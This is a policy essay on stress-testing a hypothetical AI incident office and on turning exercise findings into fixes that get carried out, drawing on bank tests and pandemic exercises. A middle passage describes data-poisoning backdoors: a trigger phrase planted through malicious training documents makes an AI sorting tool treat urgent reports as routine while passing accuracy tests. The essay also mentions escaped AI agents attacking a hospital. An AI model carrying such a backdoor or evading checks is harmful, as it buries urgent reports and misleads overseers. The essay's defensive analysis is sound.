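The incident office has no capital, so it can't copy the first kind of test directly. A capital ratio is unusually convenient because it puts bad loans, fines and falling share prices into the same unit. A slow order and a wrongful order have no common unit, and any formula that combined them would contain a hidden judgment about how many hours of delay are as bad as one hospital losing its software. The office would do better to set a separate limit for each.

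The operational tests are a closer model. For payments and settlement, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it is prepared to accept. It revised this tolerance after the 2022 test. A court could set one for urgent hearings, and a benefits office could set one for late payments. The incident office's existing 48-hour limit could serve as its tolerance.

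A bank can also build up capital without knowing what the next crisis will be, an advantage that is harder for the incident office to reproduce. The nearest equivalent is spare capacity that the office can move between tasks, such as lawyers who can also sort reports or a contract for extra analysts at weekends. But spare staff look wasteful in a quiet year, and they can't replace a missing legal power.

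Supervisors can require a bank to hand over its figures, but they have less access to the technology companies that banks depend on. Britain has a scheme for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers into it by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden wrote that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier. The incident office can demand documents from developers, but an outsider testing the office would need a similar right to see the office's logs, including the embarrassing ones, so that the office could not choose which weekends the tester saw.

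The Bank's practice of repeating its tests is easier to copy. It runs its capital test every other year and gives several banks the same scenario, so it can compare them with one another and with their own past results. A country has only one incident office, so it has no others to compare it with, but the office can repeat a few fixed tasks each year, such as sorting the same number of reports without AI. Results on those tasks show whether the office is improving, and changing the rest of the scenario makes it harder for staff to rehearse the answers.

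Sanctions are the hardest part to apply to a public office, because a fine takes money from the service it provides and closing it leaves nobody to do the work. Financial regulators don't rely only on fines. Their draft guidance on cyber resilience, published in November, creates no new rules, but they expect it to prompt firms to find and fix gaps. They have also told firms that they will give resilience much more weight in supervision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). A legislature could similarly require the incident office's director to explain each missed limit publicly and repeat the test within six months.

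Heavy penalties would also make people less candid. A firm can admit in a voluntary, exploratory test that it doesn't know how to restore a system, but if it expects a penalty, it will consult its lawyers before admitting anything. The incident office could hold a private exercise each spring to look for weaknesses, then a formal test each autumn, with published results, to check whether it has fixed them.

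## Turning findings into mitigations that get carried out

If the incident office tests itself every spring and autumn, it will soon have more findings than it can act on. It has to choose which failures to deal with, check that the fixes don't cause new failures, and make sure somebody carries the fixes out. Institutions often fail at the last step. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. In June 2020, with Covid-19 already in the country, it still hadn't finished acting on 14 of them.

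### Matching measures to failures

People tend to think only of preventing a failure, so it helps to also write down ways to detect it, limit its harm and recover from it. The table lists such measures for four of the incident office's failure modes.

| Failure mode | Prevent | Detect | Limit the harm | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload by volume | Give hospitals and developers a separate, verified channel. | Sound an alarm when 50 reports are waiting. | Bring in lawyers trained to sort reports. | Read the whole backlog, including reports that staff skipped. |
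| Decisions slower than events | Let a deputy sign orders. | Alert the director 12 and 24 hours after a credible report. | Ask the developer to limit the model while the office decides. | Help victims restore their systems from backups. |
| Shared failure of AI tools | Use different models for sorting and assessment. | Plant a fake urgent report every week. | Switch to sorting by hand. | Re-sort every report since the last planted one that the tool caught. |
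| Capture | Bar staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave. | Count the orders that the office softened without new evidence. | Have an outsider review draft orders. | Reopen the softened cases. |

Recovery is the easiest column to neglect. If an AI tool has buried urgent reports for three weeks, someone has to go back and read them, because replacing the tool does not help the people who sent them.

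Sometimes a cell will stay empty. The office can't stop strangers from sending false reports, for example, so it has to rely more on noticing a flood of them early and coping with it.

### No-regret options and hedges

Letting a deputy sign orders is close to a no-regret option, meaning one worth taking in any of the futures considered. It takes a few pages of legal drafting, and it helps whether the next emergency is an AI attack or a weekend when the director is ill. The office can check whether a measure is no-regret by asking if it would still be worthwhile in the future where it looks worst. The Robot Insurgency players' idea of isolating data centres might not have passed this test.

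A hedge fails this check because it wastes money or causes inconvenience in some futures. It is worth adopting only if its protection in others is valuable enough. Hedges can also vary in size. Suppose a permanent weekend shift costs £1 million a year, while a contract for outside analysts costs £100,000 a year plus £60,000 for each weekend they work. The contract is cheaper if the office needs them on fewer than 15 weekends a year. But in a national emergency five other agencies may call the same analysts, so the contract should state who gets them first.

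The office should start on the no-regret options immediately, without waiting for the argument about hedges to be settled. For each hedge, it should write down the signposts and triggers that would lead it to expand or cancel the measure.

### Measures that cause new failures

The office's power to order a model offline can do harm. A director could abuse it by switching off a model whose answers embarrass the government. An attacker could forge an order, or send convincing false reports about a model that hospitals use so that the office orders it offline. If developers build a remote switch so that they can obey quickly, attackers will try to take control of that too.

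The safeguards have side effects. Requiring a second signature makes abuse harder, but then the office has to reach two people on a Saturday night. Other safeguards take less time. A developer can confirm an order by calling back on a number agreed beforehand, which takes five minutes. The office can also publish every order within a week, which lets outsiders spot a pattern of abuse and doesn't delay any order.

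*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a less familiar danger with AI tools, in which an outsider tampers with a model by placing text where its developer collects training data. The model may then behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. The paper cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. An attacker who planted one in the incident office's sorting tool could make it treat any report containing the phrase as routine. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem, because the phrase wouldn't be in the test.

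Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to run exercises in which intelligence staff attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison the models. An office of 40 people can't do that, but it could run a second model from another developer over the same reports and have a person read every report on which the two disagree. Both models may have learned from the same public text and may make the same mistakes, so staff should also read a random sample of the reports on which the models agree.

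### Choosing measures as a set

The measure that looks like the best bargain may be the wrong one to buy, because its value depends on what else the office buys. Suppose the office wants to deal with six failure modes:

1. overload by volume
2. decisions slower than events
3. lost attribution
4. unclear category
5. gradual loss of human competence
6. shared failure of AI tools

It has a budget of 6 units and four measures to choose from.

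| Measure | Failure modes covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| M1: an AI system that sorts reports and traces attacks | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| M2: an agreement with cloud companies and other regulators on who traces attackers and who handles which cases | 3, 4 | 1 |
| M3: regular practice on old cases without AI | 5 | 1 |
| M4: a weekend shift of the office's own analysts, who sort reports by hand | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 5 |

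An obvious approach is to keep buying whichever affordable measure covers the most new failure modes per unit of cost. The office first buys M2, which covers two failure modes for 1 unit. M3 now covers one new failure mode per unit, compared with 0.8 for M4 and 0.5 for M1, so the office buys M3 next. With 4 units left, it can't afford M4, so it buys M1. This uses the whole budget and covers everything except the shared failure of AI tools.

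M2 and M4 together also cost 6 units, and they cover all six failure modes. M3 is good value on its own, but it adds nothing once the office has M4, and buying it leaves the office one unit short of M4's price. The first set is even worse than its count of covered failure modes indicates, because M1 is itself an AI system that does two jobs and so would introduce the failure mode that the set leaves uncovered.

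To avoid this, the office can compare whole sets of measures. Four measures give only 16 combinations, 11 of them affordable here. Twenty measures give about a million, which a computer can check in seconds.

Counting covered failures is still crude because it assumes that every measure works. Suppose each one has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. M2 and M4 would then cover 4.8 failure modes on average, compared with about 4.2 for M1, M2 and M3. But M4 is the only measure in its set that covers four of the failure modes, so there is a 20 per cent chance that at least four go uncovered, compared with about 7 per cent for the other set. A director who chooses M2 and M4 should therefore look for a cheap backup for the weekend shift. If some failures are more serious than others, the office can give them more weight before comparing the sets.

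### Coordination after prevention fails

The office can choose its own measures, but it can't fix a failure of coordination between two other organisations. Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. The policies set out which test results would make a company hold back a model, but give much less detail on how the company would decide what to do in a crisis. A cloud provider or a regulator therefore can't plan around those decisions, and some of the most important conversations would first take place during the emergency.

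Mengesha gives an economic explanation for the neglect. Preparedness benefits almost everyone, but the cost falls on whoever pays for standby staff or delays a release, so each organisation has a reason to wait for the others. A vague plan also leaves a company more room to bargain. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes the problem worse. In experiments on climate cooperation that the paper cites, players could pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even though they understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed.

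Older fields have ways of dealing with this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an accident.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to these scenarios. Each plan would name a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.

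Suppose the scenario is that escaped AI agents attack a hospital. The developer plans to keep three engineers on call every night and to revoke the agents' access within an hour of learning of an attack. The hospital plans to call the developer. Each plan looks sensible alone, but someone who reads them together will notice that the hospital may not know which developer to call and has no night number for any of them. It might therefore take days for the developer to learn of the attack and for the hour to start, as would have happened in July.

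### Secrecy, cheap promises and cost

The registry is only a proposal so far. An attacker who obtained a filed plan would learn which triggers to stay below and how long a response takes. Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios but restricting the plans to the authority and the organisations concerned. That protects the plans only if none of those organisations leaks them or gets hacked. It would be safer to share only the parts that others need, such as who calls whom and what a company might switch off, and to leave out the exact detection thresholds.

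Companies could also promise things they don't intend to do. Putting a date on each plan lets people compare the promise with what the company later did. Mengesha would add bonds that a company forfeits if its trigger is met and it doesn't act. The bond would have to be large. If taking a model offline for a day costs a developer £20 million and its bond is £5 million, it saves £15 million by breaking the promise, before counting the damage to its reputation. Lawyers would also argue about whether the trigger had been met, as they can about when a company "discovers" an incident.

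The proposal would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could earn these just by hiring someone who writes good plans. Mengesha acknowledges the risks of empty compliance and of people mistaking a filed plan for preparation. The second risk could leave the hospital worse off than if there were no registry, if it stopped keeping paper records because the developer had promised to act within an hour. Unannounced drills would help with both problems. For example, the authority could call the developer's night number and time how long it takes to reach someone who can revoke access.

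If 30 organisations each file plans for 20 scenarios, the authority would have 600 plans to review. At two working days each, that would occupy more than five analysts for a year, over a third of the incident office's 15. A pilot with eight organisations and three scenarios would produce 24 plans and take about 48 working days to review. Such a pilot fits the proposal, which starts with willing participants, a small set of scenarios and regular tabletop exercises, without waiting for an international agreement.

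### Building powers now and postponing strict rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI focus more on whether governments will be able to act than on what they will promise. They recommend that governments avoid strict AI rules for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate later. Governments would collect reports from developers, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire experts, perhaps including a reserve of people from industry who could advise in an emergency.

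Legislatures would also let an agency update some definitions. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047 to illustrate the risk of fixing a definition in legislation. The bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, and within months of its passage the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

These measures would place a light burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the costs, and the essay is much less cautious about those. It argues that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify almost any realistic expense. This ignores what else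 the officials involved could be doing. A government can find money in a week, but it has a limited number of experienced officials and may need them for another emergency.

People who want AI companies to innovate without asking permission object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can supervise the officials, and that powers to collect information and hire staff are hard to abuse. This is a good defence of the measures they list, but it doesn't cover a power to switch models off. They deliberately left broader emergency powers off the list because a government could use them to punish its enemies. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using wartime powers against the company over its position in a contract negotiation.

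The incident office can't follow them completely. With good information but no emergency power, it could only watch an attack like the one in July. Its emergency order lets it act, and the 72-hour limit restricts how long anyone can misuse that power.

Other critics want strict rules immediately, such as licensing all advanced models or banning their development. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology and that laws are hard to reverse. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping almost obsolete as soon as Congress passed it. They add that supporters of a ban should want more capable regulators anyway, since a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon.

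The disagreement depends largely on how much warning there will be. If a legislature needs a year to pass a strict law and waits for clear evidence of danger that arrives only six months before the harm, the law will come too late. A government can reduce this risk by passing a law now that takes effect only when a stated trigger is met. Winter and Bullock favour such rules, though someone still has to choose the trigger.

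Whoever is right, an institution should consider how long each measure takes to put in place. The incident office can list phone numbers for reaching people at night in an afternoon, but it may need a year to recruit and train an analyst and two years to obtain a new legal power. It should start on the slow measures early, even if they aren't its top priorities.

### What became of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

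The final report on Cygnus, held in October 2016, found British preparations "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In *Lloyd*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, Peters reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government kept the lessons secret from local government. Social care was one of the main weaknesses, and local councils are responsible for much of it in England.

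According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 to carry out the work by 2018. The board completed some of the work on managing excess deaths and a draft emergency bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. By January 2020 it had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would cope with a surge of patients, or reviewing the 2011 national flu strategy. Wales had completed 15 of its actions and left 7 undone.

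Many witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which drew officials away from pandemic planning in all four nations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that this caused delay but concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It identifies other causes too. Officials wrote long plans instead of building the capacity that the plans described, and people who changed jobs took their knowledge of earlier exercises with them. The government had also effectively abolished the Cabinet-level committee that started the work.

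Staff also described unfinished work in ways that hid the problem. One senior official called it "in flight", and staff called other work "de-prioritised", which meant people had stopped doing it. A minister reading these phrases could easily have thought the work was continuing.

Yellowhammer did some good as well. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it, some of whom could move to the pandemic response. The government had also learned more about its supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. General capacity built for one emergency can therefore be useful in another. But this capacity didn't produce a plan for care homes, because nobody had been told to finish one.

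One lesson did lead to action. During Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. Hunt refused, and officials developed new protocols for such decisions. A senior minister had faced the problem personally, so it didn't have to pass through a board first.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had acted properly on past exercises. This is plausible for social care, where exercises had repeatedly exposed weaknesses. But Exercise Cygnus was about flu, and planners had assumed that preparing for flu would be enough for any pandemic. Acting fully on its 22 lessons would probably not have produced a mass testing and tracing system.

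### What the Inquiry recommended

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also said that after any civil emergency exercise, governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six months that states which body will do what. They should keep all the reports in one archive that everyone involved in emergency planning can use. Every three years, each government should also tell its legislature which recommendations it has accepted or rejected, and what it would cost to accept a risk instead of reducing it.

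The Inquiry also wanted red teams from outside government to challenge emergency plans and the advice behind them. It recommended that these teams mix experts with non-experts who are good at finding flaws in arguments. The government had already promised to have outsiders challenge its risk assessments, but the Inquiry thought this too narrow, because strategies and plans can be wrong even when the assessment is right.

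The next large exercise, Pegasus, shows how a deadline can slip without anyone openly breaking it. It took place on three days in September and October 2025 and involved an invented virus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. A minister told the House of Lords that the final phase, on recovery, would follow in summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report in winter 2026, over a year after the third exercise day but only a few months after the recovery phase was due. Whether the report meets the three-month limit therefore depends on when the exercise is considered to have ended. An institution that adopts the limit should count the three months from the end of each phase.

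The government used the results before the full report came out. In March 2026 it published a strategy to replace the one from 2011, and the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* says that early findings from Pegasus "directly informed" the new one. This would be easier to check if the government listed which passages it had changed and why.

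The UK government now tracks its promises on a dashboard, according to its response to a later Inquiry report. Tracking makes a promise harder to forget, but the body that made the promise usually decides when it has been kept. For example, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marks the recommendation to simplify the emergency planning system as closed because a single ministerial committee now oversees resilience. Only an exercise or a real emergency could show whether the committee works.

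### Crimson Contagion and Eligible Receiver 97

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services also ran a pandemic exercise, Crimson Contagion, with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, a new flu virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The exercise showed that participants were unsure which agency was in charge and that the country couldn't quickly produce enough protective equipment. Officials marked the October 2019 draft report as not for disclosure. The New York Times published it the following March, when hospitals were already short of masks.

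The American government had much less time than the British one. The main part of the exercise took place in August 2019, five months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. That was too little time to rebuild the supply of protective equipment, but enough to settle who was in charge. The White House later said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on flu vaccines. Better flu vaccines would have helped in the scenario, but they were no use against a coronavirus. Confusion over leadership would have mattered in either pandemic, so resolving it was a better choice for early action.

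Eligible Receiver 97 is the usual example of an exercise that changed policy. In June 1997 a team of about 25 people from the National Security Agency attacked the US military's computer networks without warning most of the people who ran them. The team used tools that anyone could obtain to get into systems at Pacific Command and at the Pentagon's main command centre. Hardly anyone noticed, and it was unclear who was responsible for defending the networks as a whole. In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend them, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

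RAND's 1995 exercises had produced a similar warning, but their players had only discussed an invented attack. The NSA team could show generals that it had been inside their own systems, which senior officers found harder to dismiss. The Pentagon could also make the main fix, putting somebody in charge, by itself, whereas fixing social care in Britain needed money and cooperation from many separate bodies.

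The exercise was only one reason the Pentagon acted. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, real intruders broke into military computers. Officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The Pentagon set up the task force ten months later. Without the intrusion, it might have moved more slowly or lost interest. People also remember Eligible Receiver because it led to change, so it is weak evidence of how often exercises do.

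This kind of follow-through is harder to find in published accounts of AI exercises. Those from RAND and Intelligence Rising report only recommendations and changed beliefs, and the AI Futures Project's scenario changed the group's own priorities, not a government's.

To show that an exercise changed a procedure, an organiser could save a copy of the procedure beforehand and ask the responsible official to list the changes they already intend to make. Six months after the exercise, the organiser compares the current procedure with the saved copy and the list. If a change wasn't on the list and the record of the decision cites the exercise, the exercise probably contributed to the change.

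### Giving each measure an owner, a budget and a date

The incident office can keep a one-page record for each measure it adopts. The example below is for letting a deputy sign orders.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | In the spring exercise, nobody could sign an order while the director was on a flight. |
| Measure | Two named deputies may sign emergency orders when the director doesn't answer within 30 minutes. |
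| Owner | The head of the legal team, or the deputy head if that person leaves |
| Money | £15,000 for drafting and training, already in this year's budget |
| Date | 30 June |
| Proof | The signed legal authority, and a test order from each deputy |
| New failure to watch for | An attacker keeps the director's phone busy and tricks a deputy. |
| Retest | An unannounced weekend in September, run by someone outside the legal team |

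Each mitigation should have a person as its owner, because a board can go a year without meeting and no individual member is at fault. The mitigation's record should also identify money the office already has to pay for it. A measure that depends on next year's budget request should stay on a separate list, so the director can see that nobody is working on it.

Each measure should be marked "done", "not done" or "dropped", and "partly done" counts as "not done". The office will sometimes have good reason to drop a measure, as Britain may have had when it moved staff to Yellowhammer. When it does, the director should sign a sentence stating which failure the office is accepting and until when, and send it to whoever oversees the office. This takes a few minutes and stops a pause from becoming permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

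The owner of a measure shouldn't run its retest. To retest the deputies, a tester could wait until the director is away, then send one credible report among 300 false ones on a Saturday. The office passes if, within 48 hours, a deputy either signs an order or refuses in writing. If the deputy signs in time but sends the order to the wrong developer, the original measure has still worked, and the office opens a new record for the mistake, with its own owner and date.
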